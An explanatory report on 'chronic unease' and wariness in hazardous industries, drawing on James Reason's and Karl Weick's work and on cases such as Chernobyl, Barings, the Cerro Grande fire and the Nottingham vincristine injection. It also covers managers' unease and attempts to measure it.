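# Chronic unease: staying wary of accidents in organizations that rarely have them, and what AI labs can learn from it

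## What is chronic unease, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Chronic unease is a lasting, moderate discomfort about risk that keeps people looking for what could go wrong. The term comes from research on safety in hazardous industries such as nuclear power, aviation and oil. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) describes it as "constant wariness towards the management of risks". Its opposite is complacency, the belief that risks are under control because nothing bad has happened lately.

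The British psychologist James Reason (1938–2025) popularised the term in 1997. His favourite illustration was the grey squirrel, which has few predators and mostly ignores people, yet keeps up "chronic unease and a twitchy vigilance" (Reason, 2008, *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*). His neighbours' chickens pecked without keeping watch, and a vixen took them.

Reason came to the subject by studying small domestic errors. Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026) recall in their memoir *James Reason* that he had staff and students keep diaries of "actions not as planned", and his book on these errors included slips like spooning cat food into a teapot. By 1982 he was arguing that such slips differ little from the errors that precede disasters, like the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife that killed 583 people. But he lacked an account of the organization around the person who slips. He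 got part of it from the sociologist Barry Turner, whose study of British accident inquiries had traced disasters to weaknesses that built up over years. The two met in January 1987, when Reason gave a seminar in Exeter, and Turner and his colleagues argued this to him afterwards.

### Accidents too rare to learn from

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) distinguishes individual accidents from organizational ones. In an individual accident, a person or small group is often both the cause and the victim, and the harm stays local. An organizational accident has many causes involving people at different levels of a company, and it can devastate people who had nothing to do with the work. It is also extremely rare in any one industry.

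Such accidents are rare because the systems have defences in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes harm. Some layers are hardware, such as automatic shutdowns and containment walls, and others are procedures, drills and the people in the cockpit or control room. Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through only when holes in all the slices line up. Errors and rule violations by front-line staff open holes that soon close again. Other holes come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by designers, builders, managers or maintenance crews. These can go unnoticed for years until they combine with other failures.

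When accidents are rare, people lose the evidence they would need to tell whether they are still safe. When Reason wrote, the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years. He warned that at such rates, year-to-year changes are more likely to be noise than a sign of how safe the system is.

An airline that makes 200,000 departures a year at that rate should expect one fatal accident every five years, and about 82% of its years will pass without any. If its maintenance deteriorates and the risk doubles, about 67% of its years will still pass without an accident. Managers therefore learn almost nothing from one accident-free year about whether their risk has doubled. Five such years in a row would give them slightly stronger evidence, since the chance of that run is 37% at the original risk and 14% at the doubled risk, but this evidence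 is still weak and takes five years to gather.

The best-known description of the problem comes from the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, who called safety a "dynamic non-event". It is a non-event because a safe day goes as expected and draws no attention, and it is dynamic because people have to constantly adjust what they do to make it so. Staff who see nothing happening conclude that nothing will happen if they carry on as before, so they overlook the work that prevents accidents and may cut it.

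They may also start to excel at something else. Reason gives the example of the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s. Britain was not at war with any major power, steam power had left sailors with too little to do, and captains won promotion for how brightly their ships shone. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

Some organizations seem to escape this drift. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations, meaning that they run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than one would expect. Research on them began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, as Karlene Roberts recounts in *Organizing for Reliability*. In the interview *Sense and Reliability* (2003), Weick listed the standard examples, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air-traffic-control teams. Reason wrote in *Human error* (2000)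 that these organizations are "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure". Weick and his colleagues count this preoccupation among the five habits they ascribe to them.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that this literature does not separate reliability from safety. A valve can do exactly what its designers specified, every time, and still contribute to an accident if the specification was wrong. Reason himself switched between the two words, quoting Weick in 1998 as saying that safety is a dynamic non-event and in 2008 as saying that reliability is. Weick's observation about attention holds for both, but a record of smooth operation is weaker evidence of safety than the high-reliability label suggests.

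### Reason's argument

Reason made his case in a 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, and again in the 1998 article. He starts from a side effect of defences in depth. The layers make a bad accident much less likely, but they also distance operators from the process they control, and often from the hazard itself. Conditions in a mine may be brutal, but the danger is in plain sight, and most miners stay wary even where managers supply poor tools and protective equipment. They lapse now and then, and some get hurt, but they do not disregard the danger for long. Operators in a nuclear control room get few reminders of the hazard in their daily work.

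Meanwhile, latent conditions accumulate. No one person can understand a whole nuclear plant or know all the weaknesses in its defences, so some will always go uncorrected. Reason grants that this is true even of excellent organizations. He believes they differ from others in what they do about the weaknesses they already know of.

The layers of defence are varied and spread through the organization, so a fault in one, such as a bad weld, doesn't weaken another, such as the training programme. For holes in many layers to become more likely to line up, something has to affect all the layers at once. Reason proposes that this is culture, meaning the values, beliefs and ways of working that people in an organization share. A poor safety culture produces more front-line errors, because managers tolerate bad training and unclear procedures, and more violations, because staff come to believe that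 output matters more than the rules. It also creates more latent conditions through skimped maintenance and neglected emergency drills. Worst of all, in his view, people work around known gaps instead of fixing them, as in the uneventful years that the anthropologist Constance Perin called "the unrocked boat".

Reason traces all of these effects to a failure to understand and fear the hazards. The power of a safety culture therefore comes from "not forgetting to be afraid".

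The claim that only culture can reach every layer is too strong. A company-wide budget cut also reaches every layer, and a design flaw shared by several safeguards can too. Reason does count cost-cutting among the "cultural drivers" of accidents, along with time pressure and indifference to hazards. But if culture includes budgets, schedules and managers' priorities, it is almost true by definition that culture lies behind organizational accidents, and the claim is much less useful for predicting which company will have the next one.

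His statistical evidence is also weak. In chapter 9, *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) points out that the world's airlines fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between carriers, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. He thought differences in safety culture probably explained most of this variation. That may be right, but he doesn't separate the effect of culture from those of money, airports, weather or national regulation. And if accidents are too rare to show whether one airline is getting safer, they are also an unreliable way to rank many airlines.

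Researchers also disagree about whether accidents can always be prevented. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in some technologies, including nuclear power, because their parts interact in complex ways and failures spread quickly. He thought people should not use some of these technologies. Pidgeon and colleagues place Reason and Turner on the other side, because if disasters grow slowly out of mundane weaknesses, people can in principle find those weaknesses in time. Chronic unease is most useful if Reason and Turner are right. In any technology that fits Perrow's account, wary staff may postpone an accident but cannot rule it out.

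### Chernobyl and Barings

The test that destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an attempt to make reactors safer. If a plant lost outside power, the pumps that cooled the core would stop, and the diesel generators would need some minutes to take over. The managers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning, could supply electricity until then. Other stations had declined the experiment because it meant bypassing safety systems. Chernobyl's staff had tried it before with those systems on and had not got a sustained current, and this time they planned to switch off the emergency core cooling. According to Reason, nobody at the plant thought this was dangerous. One manager told the investigator Valeri Legasov that a nuclear power plant was only a big samovar.

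During the night, an operator's error let the power drop to a level at which this type of reactor could run out of control. The operators continued the test, disabling one safety system after another in the last half hour. They tried to shut the reactor down only in the final minute, when it was too late. They had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid. Reason concluded that "they had never learned to be afraid".

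The operators had never learned this because the Soviet authorities released no information about nuclear accidents, even to people in the industry who needed it. According to Grigori Medvedev, a nuclear engineer whom Reason quotes, power stations went 35 years without notifying each other of accidents. Reason's 1998 account dwells on the operators' arrogance, but his 1987 analysis gave more attention to what he then called latent errors in design, organization and management, which made the reactor inherently unsafe. Urging the operators to worry more would have done little good unless someone had also told them what their reactor did at low power.

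Barings Bank is a different kind of case because its managers had the information. Shortly before the bank collapsed in 1995 under the losses of its Singapore office, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore dealings were unaccounted for. The Group Treasurer later admitted that they should have reconciled the accounts before doing anything else, but "there was always something else more pressing." Reason translates this as "We were not sufficiently alarmed to do anything about it".

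People at Chernobyl lacked the facts that would have frightened them, but people at Barings were not frightened enough even though they had the facts. The two cases suggest that information alone will not keep an organization wary, although Reason sometimes writes as if it would. Both accounts also start from a disaster and work backwards. Plenty of firms must have confident staff and accounts that do not balance, and most of them presumably survive. Without knowing how many, we cannot say how much the lack of fear contributed to these disasters.

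### From "chronic suspicion" to "intelligent wariness"

The term "chronic unease" goes back to a phrase in Weick's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). Weick discussed the structural failures behind the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland, a Norwegian oil rig, and wrote that reliability requires "a chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge". In *Enhancing Safety Performance* (2018), Flin quotes this passage and credits Reason's 1997 book with changing the phrase to "chronic unease" and contrasting it with complacency.

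Replacing "suspicion" with "unease" made the idea less specific. Weick meant suspicion of small deviations that might grow, whereas a person can be uneasy all day without looking at anything in particular.

Reason seems to have seen the difficulty. He made the whole argument of his 1998 article without the words "chronic unease", using instead "intelligent and respectful wariness", a phrase from his 1997 chapter. By 2008 he was describing chronic unease, "the continual expectation that things can and will go wrong", as the one defining characteristic of high-reliability organizations, and using "intelligent wariness" for the state that an organization and its front-line staff should try to maintain.

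The word "intelligent" distinguishes this wariness from plain anxiety. In the 1997 chapter, Reason describes organizations that find some technique for lowering their collective anxiety and then repeat it whether or not it works. After each incident, managers write another procedure, or they blame someone and order retraining. Everybody feels that something has been done, but the system may be no safer than before. Intelligent wariness instead draws on data about hazards, so people can check whether their worries are the right ones.

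### An informed culture

An organization that has too few accidents to learn from needs another source of safety data. Reason proposes a safety information system, in which people collect and analyse incidents and near misses, which he calls "free lessons", regularly check what he calls the system's vital signs, and share the results with everyone concerned. Where this works, the people who manage and operate the system know its current hazards and the state of its defences without having to learn them from an accident. Reason calls this an informed culture and says that in most important respects it is the same as a safety culture.

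The airline from the earlier calculation shows why near misses help. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 fatal accidents a year is practically invisible, but if near misses also double, from 300 a year to 600, the change is obvious within months. This holds only if crews report near misses as readily in the bad year as in the good one, and if near misses have the same causes as accidents.

In the 1997 chapter, an informed culture has four interdependent parts. The first is a reporting culture, in which staff are willing to report near misses and their own errors. They will do so only in a just culture, where people trust that honest reports bring no punishment and know which acts do. Reason rejects a blanket "no-blame" policy, because workers who see a reckless colleague go unpunished stop taking management seriously. A flexible culture lets control pass to the experts on the spot when events speed up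 or become dangerous, then return to the normal hierarchy. A learning culture draws the right conclusions from its data and has the will to carry out major reforms. Barings failed on this last part, about which Reason gives the least practical advice.

Reason gives advice on where to draw the line of blame. In two cases he takes from the safety consultant David Marx, technicians inspecting an aircraft at night miss the same crack in the fuselage. The first used a proper work stand and bright lights, while the second only walked underneath with a flashlight to save effort. Neither meant to miss the crack, but the second chose to work in a way that made the error likely. Reason adds a third technician, who also used only a flashlight, but because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was due to leave. This technician broke the rules too, yet most of the responsibility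 lies with the company. A test proposed by the airline captain Neil Johnston helps to sort such cases by asking whether someone else with the same training would have acted differently in the same situation. If the answer is probably no, blaming the person only hides the fault in the system.

### Why practices come before attitudes

Reason thought that trying to persuade adults to be more wary rarely works. He distinguished what an organization *is* (its members' values and beliefs) from what it *has* (its structures, controls and routines). He sided with the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, who found that collective values are extremely difficult to change on purpose, while practices are fairly manageable. Reason added that attitudes can change after practices do: "acting and doing, shaped by organizational controls, can lead to thinking and believing". A disaster can make people wary overnight,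 but Reason observed that such changes are too often short-lived.

His best examples are two reporting schemes in aviation. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 a month in the mid-1990s. The scheme made reporting easy and took away much of the reason to keep quiet, without anyone first having to change the pilots' values.

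At British Airways, which promised crews that it would not normally discipline anyone for what they reported, the rate at which crews filed reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. The number of reports graded severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Crews were filing far more reports by then than when the scheme began, so the drop is unlikely to be due to crews staying silent. These figures come from one airline over two years, with no other airline for comparison, and they depend on how the airline's own system graded each report.

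These numbers support the first half of Reason's claim, that new practices can change what people do within a few years. Reason asserts the second half, that people who act warily come to feel wary, in his 1998 article without citing measurements of how pilots felt about risk before and after they began to file reports. Hofstede's finding does not support the second half either, because it concerns only how much easier practices are to change than values.

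## How does wariness become something people do?

If practices have to come before attitudes, an organization that wants wary staff must decide which practices to start with. The best-known list is in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), where Weick and his fellow organizational scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits of high-reliability organizations. Together these habits make up mindful organizing, the way a group notices small problems and corrects them early. Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles (2022), in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, stress that mindful organizing consists of what people in a group do together, including how they respond to what they notice, rather than what happens inside anyone's head.

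### Five habits of a wary group

Weick and Sutcliffe explain the habits mainly through a fire where people often failed to practise them. On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to clear 300 acres of fuel before it could feed a larger fire. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings at Los Alamos.

The first habit is preoccupation with failure, which means treating any lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper that introduced the habits, mentions a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, even though all the aircraft had to be grounded as a result. At Cerro Grande there were plenty of small failures to worry about. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks.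 The crew could not put out the inner edge of the first strip they burned, and by midnight many of them were so tired that Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent most of the crew down the mountain. Six people stayed to hold the fire. When Powell phoned for a fresh crew at three in the morning, the dispatcher said the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

The second habit, reluctance to simplify, means checking whether one's picture of the situation leaves out something important. The crew did this when they burned a single acre as a test before lighting the rest. But Powell had already rated the burn's complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the National Park Service's scale of 1, 3 and 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. The burn was therefore rated low to moderate in complexity when it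 should have been rated moderate to high, and Powell was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of what is happening at the front line. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter who had come to observe, went back to the fire at six in the morning. He saw that it was moving faster than expected and no fresh crew was on its way, so he phoned the park superintendent. The dispatch office was much less sensitive. Its staff refused to release a crew until someone declared the fire escaped, although the people on the mountain needed the crew to contain it. The crew arrived at eleven, when the firefighters it relieved had been working for nearly thirty hours.

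Some errors will get through anyway, and commitment to resilience means being ready to catch them while they are still small. Reason gives an example in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, from Jane Carthey's observations of heart surgery on newborns. A surgeon forgot to remove a swab from the sac around the heart. The scrub nurse counted one swab too few and said so several times, but the surgeon carried on. After ten minutes, the nurse announced that she would pass no more instruments. The surgeon then had to look for the swab, and found that it had been pressing on a coronary artery.

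The last habit is deference to expertise, which means that whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. In another of Carthey's cases, a scan showed that a baby had a rare pattern of coronary arteries that the surgeon had never managed to repair. The surgeon asked a colleague with good results in such cases to operate instead, and the operation succeeded. According to Reason, this was not easy, because surgeons expected a good consultant to cope with anything.

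Weick and Sutcliffe say that the first three habits help people anticipate trouble and the last two help them contain it. The habits can also conflict, because too much deference to an expert can make everyone else less attentive. Weick and Sutcliffe raise this as a possibility, though a remote one, after Gleason took charge on the Friday morning. Others may have watched the fire less closely because they trusted a man of his reputation to notice anything important.

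Cerro Grande illustrates the habits well, but it is poor evidence that they prevent disasters. Weick and Sutcliffe knew how the fire ended when they picked out the warning signs, and the worst damage came after winds of up to 50 miles an hour that nobody had expected. The official board of inquiry concluded that people's judgments were not unreasonable given what they knew before the burn. To find out whether groups with more of these habits have fewer accidents, researchers have to measure both the habits and the accidents.

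### Stable thinking and varied action

Managers of hazardous systems usually try to make work safer by making it more consistent. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld argued in 1999 that this view of reliability is partly wrong, because people who always act the same way cannot cope with something new. As Reason retells the argument in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, ordinary efficient organizations keep their activities stable while their members' understanding of those activities varies. In high-reliability organizations, people adapt what they do to the circumstances but stay alert to unpleasant surprises and share a way of making sense of them.

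The dispatch office fits the first description. Its staff kept to their routine, but they understood a "standby" crew to be one they could release only after a fire had escaped, while the park staff thought they could have it on request. The scrub nurse fits the second. She stopped handing over instruments, the most routine part of her job, because she kept thinking that a missing swab might still be inside the patient.

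Stable routines are very good at catching known errors. The nurse knew that a swab was missing only because she had kept count, and counting swabs is a fixed routine. The argument for varied action applies to surprises and is not advice to improvise. People can also vary a routine without understanding what it was for, and this contributed to a patient's death in Nottingham.

### The Nottingham injection

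On 4 January 2001, an 18-year-old man who had largely recovered from leukaemia came to the Queen's Medical Centre for chemotherapy. He was due to receive two drugs. One was for injection into the fluid around the spinal cord (an intrathecal injection). The other, vincristine, must go into a vein and is almost always fatal if injected into the spine.

The hospital had many safeguards against this mistake. Its protocol put the two injections on different days and required the pharmacy to send the drugs in separate packages. But the patient often missed appointments, and staff doubted he would come in twice, so both syringes arrived in one bag.

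The patient turned up unexpectedly late on a Thursday afternoon, normally a quiet time on the ward, and the ward sister had gone home by the time the doctors prepared the injections. A junior doctor wanted to give them for the experience, but the rules required a specialist registrar, a more senior trainee, to supervise. The only registrar available had been in the post for three days and was not supposed to do clinical work for two weeks. He agreed to supervise because he wanted to be helpful. Each doctor overestimated what the other knew.

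The registrar handed over the syringes one at a time, reading out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not where the drug should go. When the junior doctor received the second syringe, he or she asked "vincristine intrathecally?", but the registrar did not grasp what the question meant. Staff quickly discovered the error and tried to undo the damage, but the patient died just over three weeks later.

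The official inquiry mostly recommended changes to the system. Patient Safety Learning's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* lists separate prescription charts for spinal drugs, clearer labels, agreed limits on what shadowing staff may do, and a new spinal needle with a different connection that would keep out drugs meant for a vein. The needle is probably the best of these, because it would protect the patient even if everyone in the room were new, tired and mistaken.

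Reason agreed that systems matter most, but he thought this was little help to staff on the ward. Hospitals change slowly and never find every weakness, and nurses and junior doctors can do little to make them change faster. He wanted to give these staff "error wisdom", the mental skills to recognise a situation in which errors are likely and, if possible, avoid it.

The Nottingham case led him to this idea because the registrar had plenty of warning signs that took no knowledge of vincristine to notice. The registrar was new, had no senior doctor beside him, was not meant to be treating patients yet, and had a patient who had arrived without notice. Any of these could have made him stop and ask.

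But he also had grounds to feel safe. Reason writes that he might reasonably have assumed that so many safeguards could not all have failed at once and let a bag containing both drugs reach him. The layers of protection had made him less careful, as they do operators in a control room. People's good intentions made things worse, which Reason calls "the lethal convergence of benevolence". The registrar wanted to help a colleague, and whoever put the drugs together was trying to get an unreliable patient treated.

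### Three buckets

Reason's tool for acquiring error wisdom is a mental picture of three buckets, which staff can use before they begin a task. Each bucket holds things that make an error more likely:

- **Self:** the state of the person, such as inexperience, missing knowledge, tiredness, illness or trouble at home.
- **Context:** the surroundings, such as interruptions, a shift handover, lack of time or broken equipment.
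- **Task:** how easy it is to go wrong in this particular job. People are more likely to leave out a step if it comes near the end, if the step before does not prompt it, or if they have already achieved the main goal.

Reason thought most professionals understand the first two buckets but know much less about the third, so they would need some inexpensive teaching about it.

The person rates each bucket from 1 to 3 and adds up the ratings. No bucket is ever empty, so there is no zero, and totals run from 3 to 9. A total of 3 to 5 means the risk is routine to moderate, and the advice is to proceed with caution. From 5 to 7 the risk is moderate to serious, and the advice is to be very wary. From 7 to 9 it is serious, and the advice is "If feasible, don't go there." The bands overlap at 5 and 7, but this matters little because the ratings are rough guesses. Reason adds that alarm bells should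 start ringing at 6.

Reason does not score the Nottingham registrar in the chapter. The ratings below are this report's own, based first on what the registrar could have known at the time and then on hindsight.

| Bucket | What was in it | As he could have seen it | With hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self | Three days in the post, not yet meant to do clinical work | 3 | 3 |
| Context | No senior doctor on hand, ward sister gone, patient unexpected | 3 | 3 |
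| Task | He believed that both drugs were for the spine and that his colleague knew the patient; in fact one was for a vein, on another day | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 7 | 9 |

The first total reached 7 even though the registrar had badly misjudged the task, because the other two buckets were full enough. He could also have followed the advice. The treatment was not an emergency, and a consultant was working in his own office, although a doctor in his first week may not have felt free to disturb the consultant.

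However, a more confident registrar could have given himself 2 for self and 2 for context. With 1 for the task, his total would have been 5, and he would have carried on with a little more care. The people who most need the warning may be the ones who overrate themselves. Reason's other advice might have helped, especially that professional courtesy should not stop people from checking a colleague's knowledge, particularly a stranger's.

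The scoring also estimates only how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do, so making a bed and injecting a spine can get the same total. The threshold of 6 is low, too. Rating all three buckets as middling is enough to reach it, and 17 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings do. On a busy ward, staff might reach it on most shifts, and they would soon learn to ignore the warning.

Reason supports the model with evidence that mental preparation contributes to excellence in surgery and athletics, and he observes that people are good at quick, rough ratings. Neither point shows that staff who use the buckets make fewer errors. The model is best seen as a prompt to stop for a few seconds and consider three things that people in a hurry tend to forget.

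### Teaching the habit and keeping it going

In 2005 the UK's National Patient Safety Agency set up a programme to teach this skill, at first under Carthey's management and mainly for nurses. The agency called it foresight training and defined foresight as the ability to identify, respond to and recover from the first signs that a patient might be harmed.

Nurses worked in groups with a facilitator and sorted the risk factors in a scenario into the three buckets. There were four kinds of exercise. In the first, nurses read about an incident and discussed how noticing those factors earlier would have changed it. In the second, brief accounts of incidents prompted them to tell their own, including how they had stepped in to prevent harm. The third used pairs of videos of the same situation, with the chance of an error growing in one and shrinking in the other. In the fourth, characters in an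 on-screen story asked the nurses what would happen next.

The nurses mostly liked the training but warned that it went against a nursing culture of "ploughing on to get the job done". This is a serious objection, because work waits while a nurse stops to think. Some people also saw the programme as a retreat from fixing the system. Reason reports these opinions in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* but gives no figures on errors or harm to patients, so we can't tell from his account whether the training worked.

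He said that mental skills need practice and refreshing, just as technical skills do. If managers run one training session and treat the job as done, its effects will disappear "in the press of everyday events". Staff must also feel allowed to stop, step back and ask for help.

His model for this kind of support was "Take Time, Take Charge", a programme at Western Mining Corporation in Western Australia. The company wanted its workers to stop, think and then do something about a hazard. Every day, supervisors asked workers about occasions when they had done so, and every week they reported these occasions to a management meeting. Managers acted on the cases that mattered beyond a single location, and the workers who had raised them heard what had happened as a result. One person at headquarters oversaw the whole process full-time.

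The daily question is the clever part of this design, because a worker who expects a supervisor to ask about hazards tomorrow has a reason to look for one today. The supervisor has a reason to ask because the weekly meeting is coming. This can work without anyone feeling uneasy, although some of them may come to feel that way. Workers might start to invent or exaggerate hazards to please their supervisors. Managers would discourage this by visibly following up the reports, since an invented hazard would soon waste somebody's time. Reason does not say whether accidents fell at the company, so the programme is promising but unproven.

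### When good fixes hide the fault

The programme also told managers about the hazard, which error wisdom alone does not do. A nurse who senses trouble and quietly avoids it protects one patient, but the cause is still there for the next one.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, show how common this is. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were what they call problems, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or wrong information. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. They drew someone's attention to the cause in only 7% of cases, even though a single remark to a manager or the responsible department was enough to count.

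In a typical case, a night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, so that her colleagues would have some too. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply didn't find out about the shortage. By contrast, when a new intensive care nurse wrongly left one of her unit's special beds on a cancer ward, a nurse on the ward phoned the intensive care manager to explain how it had happened, so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

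The nurses skipped breaks and stayed late without pay, so laziness does not explain the pattern. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: efficient staffing, which leaves no spare time to look for causes; empowerment, which in practice meant that managers were seldom around; and "individual vigilance", the norm that each nurse should watch for trouble and deal with it personally. The last of these is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an organization safer by making its staff more alert, because the nurses were already alert and it led them to solve problems alone. Most of those interviewed found it gratifying to work around an obstacle, and 70% believed that their manager expected them to cope by themselves.

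The study is limited because a third of the observation took place at one small hospital and the researchers did not measure how often a hidden fault later hurt a patient. But they chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so the results are unlikely to reflect unusually bad wards.

Reason had the same worry. He expected that as front-line staff got better at rescuing situations, managers would hear less about the underlying faults. Eventually some well-publicised accidents would expose the staff's fixes, and managers would respond by tightening the rules and again treating staff as the main hazard. He admitted this was speculation, but the bag with two syringes was already such a fix. It solved the problem of a patient who would not come twice, and it removed a safeguard that nobody had decided the hospital could do without.

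Tucker and Edmondson therefore recommend a different ideal employee, a "noisy complainer" who solves the immediate problem and then tells both the manager and the department that caused it. But complaints take time to deal with. The nurses in their study met a problem about every 87 minutes, or five to six times in an eight-hour shift. If 50 nurses reported every problem, managers would receive about 280 reports per shift. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, warn that a hospital whose staff suddenly became fully mindful would receive more reports than it could handle and leave many of the hazards unfixed. That would be worse than a temporary backlog, because staff who see nothing happen may stop speaking up. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on the ward used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

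## What does chronic unease consist of in managers and operators, and how much is enough?

A nurse's complaint only helps if a manager takes it seriously, so managers' wariness matters at least as much as their staff's. Flin cites a 2011 report in which researchers at Cass Business School examined major corporate crises, such as explosions and fires. They found that boards had failed to recognise risks and board members tended to ask fewer questions when things were going well.

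Flin and her fellow psychologist Laura Fruhen wanted to know how senior managers might experience chronic unease and whether those managers thought it did any good. Their sponsor, a multinational oil and gas company, had already given its operational staff materials about keeping a respectful unease towards the risks around them.

### Five components

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations often used the phrase "chronic unease" but rarely defined it. Fruhen and colleagues searched the literature for the term and found only nine articles that described it. They sorted these descriptions by theme and arrived at five components: pessimism, propensity to worry, vigilance, requisite imagination and flexible thinking.

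Fruhen's example in *How to Manage Risks with Chronic Unease* helps to tell the components apart. Air traffic control staff tell their supervisor that they broke the record for arrivals in one hour the day before. The supervisor could congratulate them or wonder what they sacrificed to do it. The table defines each component and gives an invented reaction to illustrate it.

| Component | Meaning | Kind | What the supervisor might do |
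| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimism | Expecting failures and other bad events | Trait | Assume that the extra traffic wore down some safeguard |
| Propensity to worry | Tending to react emotionally to possible failures | Trait | Lie awake wondering whether controllers now put traffic before safety |
| Vigilance | Staying alert to signals over a long period (sustained attention) | Ability | Notice that this is the third record in a month |
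| Requisite imagination | Foreseeing how a present situation could go wrong later | Ability | Picture the same hour with sudden fog |
| Flexible thinking | Looking at a problem from many angles and questioning assumptions | Ability | Ask whether skill, luck or pressure explains the record |

Flin treats pessimism as an attitude to the future that need not involve emotion, so a pessimist can calmly expect a pump to fail and order a spare. Worry is emotional, and can be either a lasting trait in people who worry about many things or a passing state about one event. The term "requisite imagination" comes from Adamski and Westrum, who defined it as "the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong".

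Nine articles are a thin basis for a psychological concept. The five components summarise what a few authors meant by a phrase, and nobody had yet checked whether they occur together in real people. Searching for the phrase also misses authors who wrote about similar ideas under other names, such as "restless mind" and "safety imagination", both of which Flin mentions.

The list also combines a feeling of discomfort with several skills, such as thinking flexibly about safety problems, and a person can have either without the other.

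### What 27 managers said

Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, looked for the components in semi-structured interviews with 27 senior managers from several energy companies. The managers talked about how they led on safety, answering prepared questions and any follow-ups. The researchers then marked each passage in the transcripts that fitted a component.

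Flexible thinking came up most often, followed by pessimism, propensity to worry, vigilance and requisite imagination. The managers also talked about experience, which was not one of the original five.

Fruhen and Flin linked managers' unease to seeking information and showing staff that they were committed to safety. Uneasy managers also used two leadership styles that textbooks often contrast: transformational leadership, which works by inspiring people, and transactional leadership, which works through clear goals and rewards.

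The managers described unease as good for safety. They saw both good and bad effects on how their teams worked together, and negative effects on the business and on themselves. These last findings are some reassurance that the sponsor didn't shape the results, because a company that had already told its staff to be uneasy is unlikely to have wanted to hear that unease was bad for business.

Interviews like these can show that experienced managers recognise the feeling and what they believe it does for them, but not that uneasy managers run safer plants, because the researchers did not compare their accident records with those of more relaxed managers. Fruhen and Flin also started with five components and looked for them, so finding all five is only weak confirmation. How often managers mentioned a component isn't a good guide to its importance either. A senior manager may talk at length about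 creative problem solving and only briefly about lying awake, because the first makes a better impression.

Passages about flexible thinking often also described something the manager did, so Fruhen and Flin suggested that flexible thinking is partly a response to unease. Fruhen's article on air traffic control develops this into a sequence. Vigilance and experience affect whether a manager notices a sign of risk, and imagination, worry and pessimism affect how uneasy the manager then becomes. Flexible thinking is the most common way of putting that unease to use.

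This sequence is more useful than the original list because it shows where wariness can fail. The managers at Barings noticed the missing money but were not uneasy enough about it. Other managers may be very uneasy but do nothing helpful, and Fruhen warns that unease on its own might make a manager less effective.

### Attempts to measure it

Fruhen and Flin proposed the five components as a basis for measuring chronic unease, but there still seems to be no validated scale, which is a questionnaire that researchers have tested to make sure it measures what it should. A simple total of the five components would not be an adequate measure. A manager who scored 5 out of 5 for worry and 1 for flexible thinking would get the same total as one with the opposite scores, if their other scores were the same, even though the first mostly worries and the second mostly solves problems.

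Psychologists already have good measures of worry by itself. According to *The Dunn Worry Questionnaire and the Paranoia Worries Questionnaire*, the most common is the Penn State Worry Questionnaire. Researchers developed it from questions put to 300 psychology students and have since used it in studies and trials with thousands of people. But it measures general worry, and someone who worries a lot in general may never think about the state of the safety valves. The newer Dunn questionnaire is even less suitable for choosing safety managers, because it is meant to measure problematic worry, a kind of unease companies should avoid, in which people expect catastrophe and feel they cannot control their thoughts.

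However, a scale can be limited to one subject. *Development and Validation of the War Worry Scale (WWS)* describes a questionnaire about worry over war, tested on young Italians who did not live in a war zone. A rare industrial accident is also a serious danger that is absent from daily life, so a similar scale for managers should be feasible.

Other researchers have measured organizations instead of people. Enya, Dempsey and Pillay (2020), in *A Study Investigating How the Characteristics of High Reliability Organisations*, built a statistical model that uses safety management factors to predict how closely construction firms resemble high-reliability organizations. The model may be useful to the industry, but a firm could do well on such factors and still have complacent managers.

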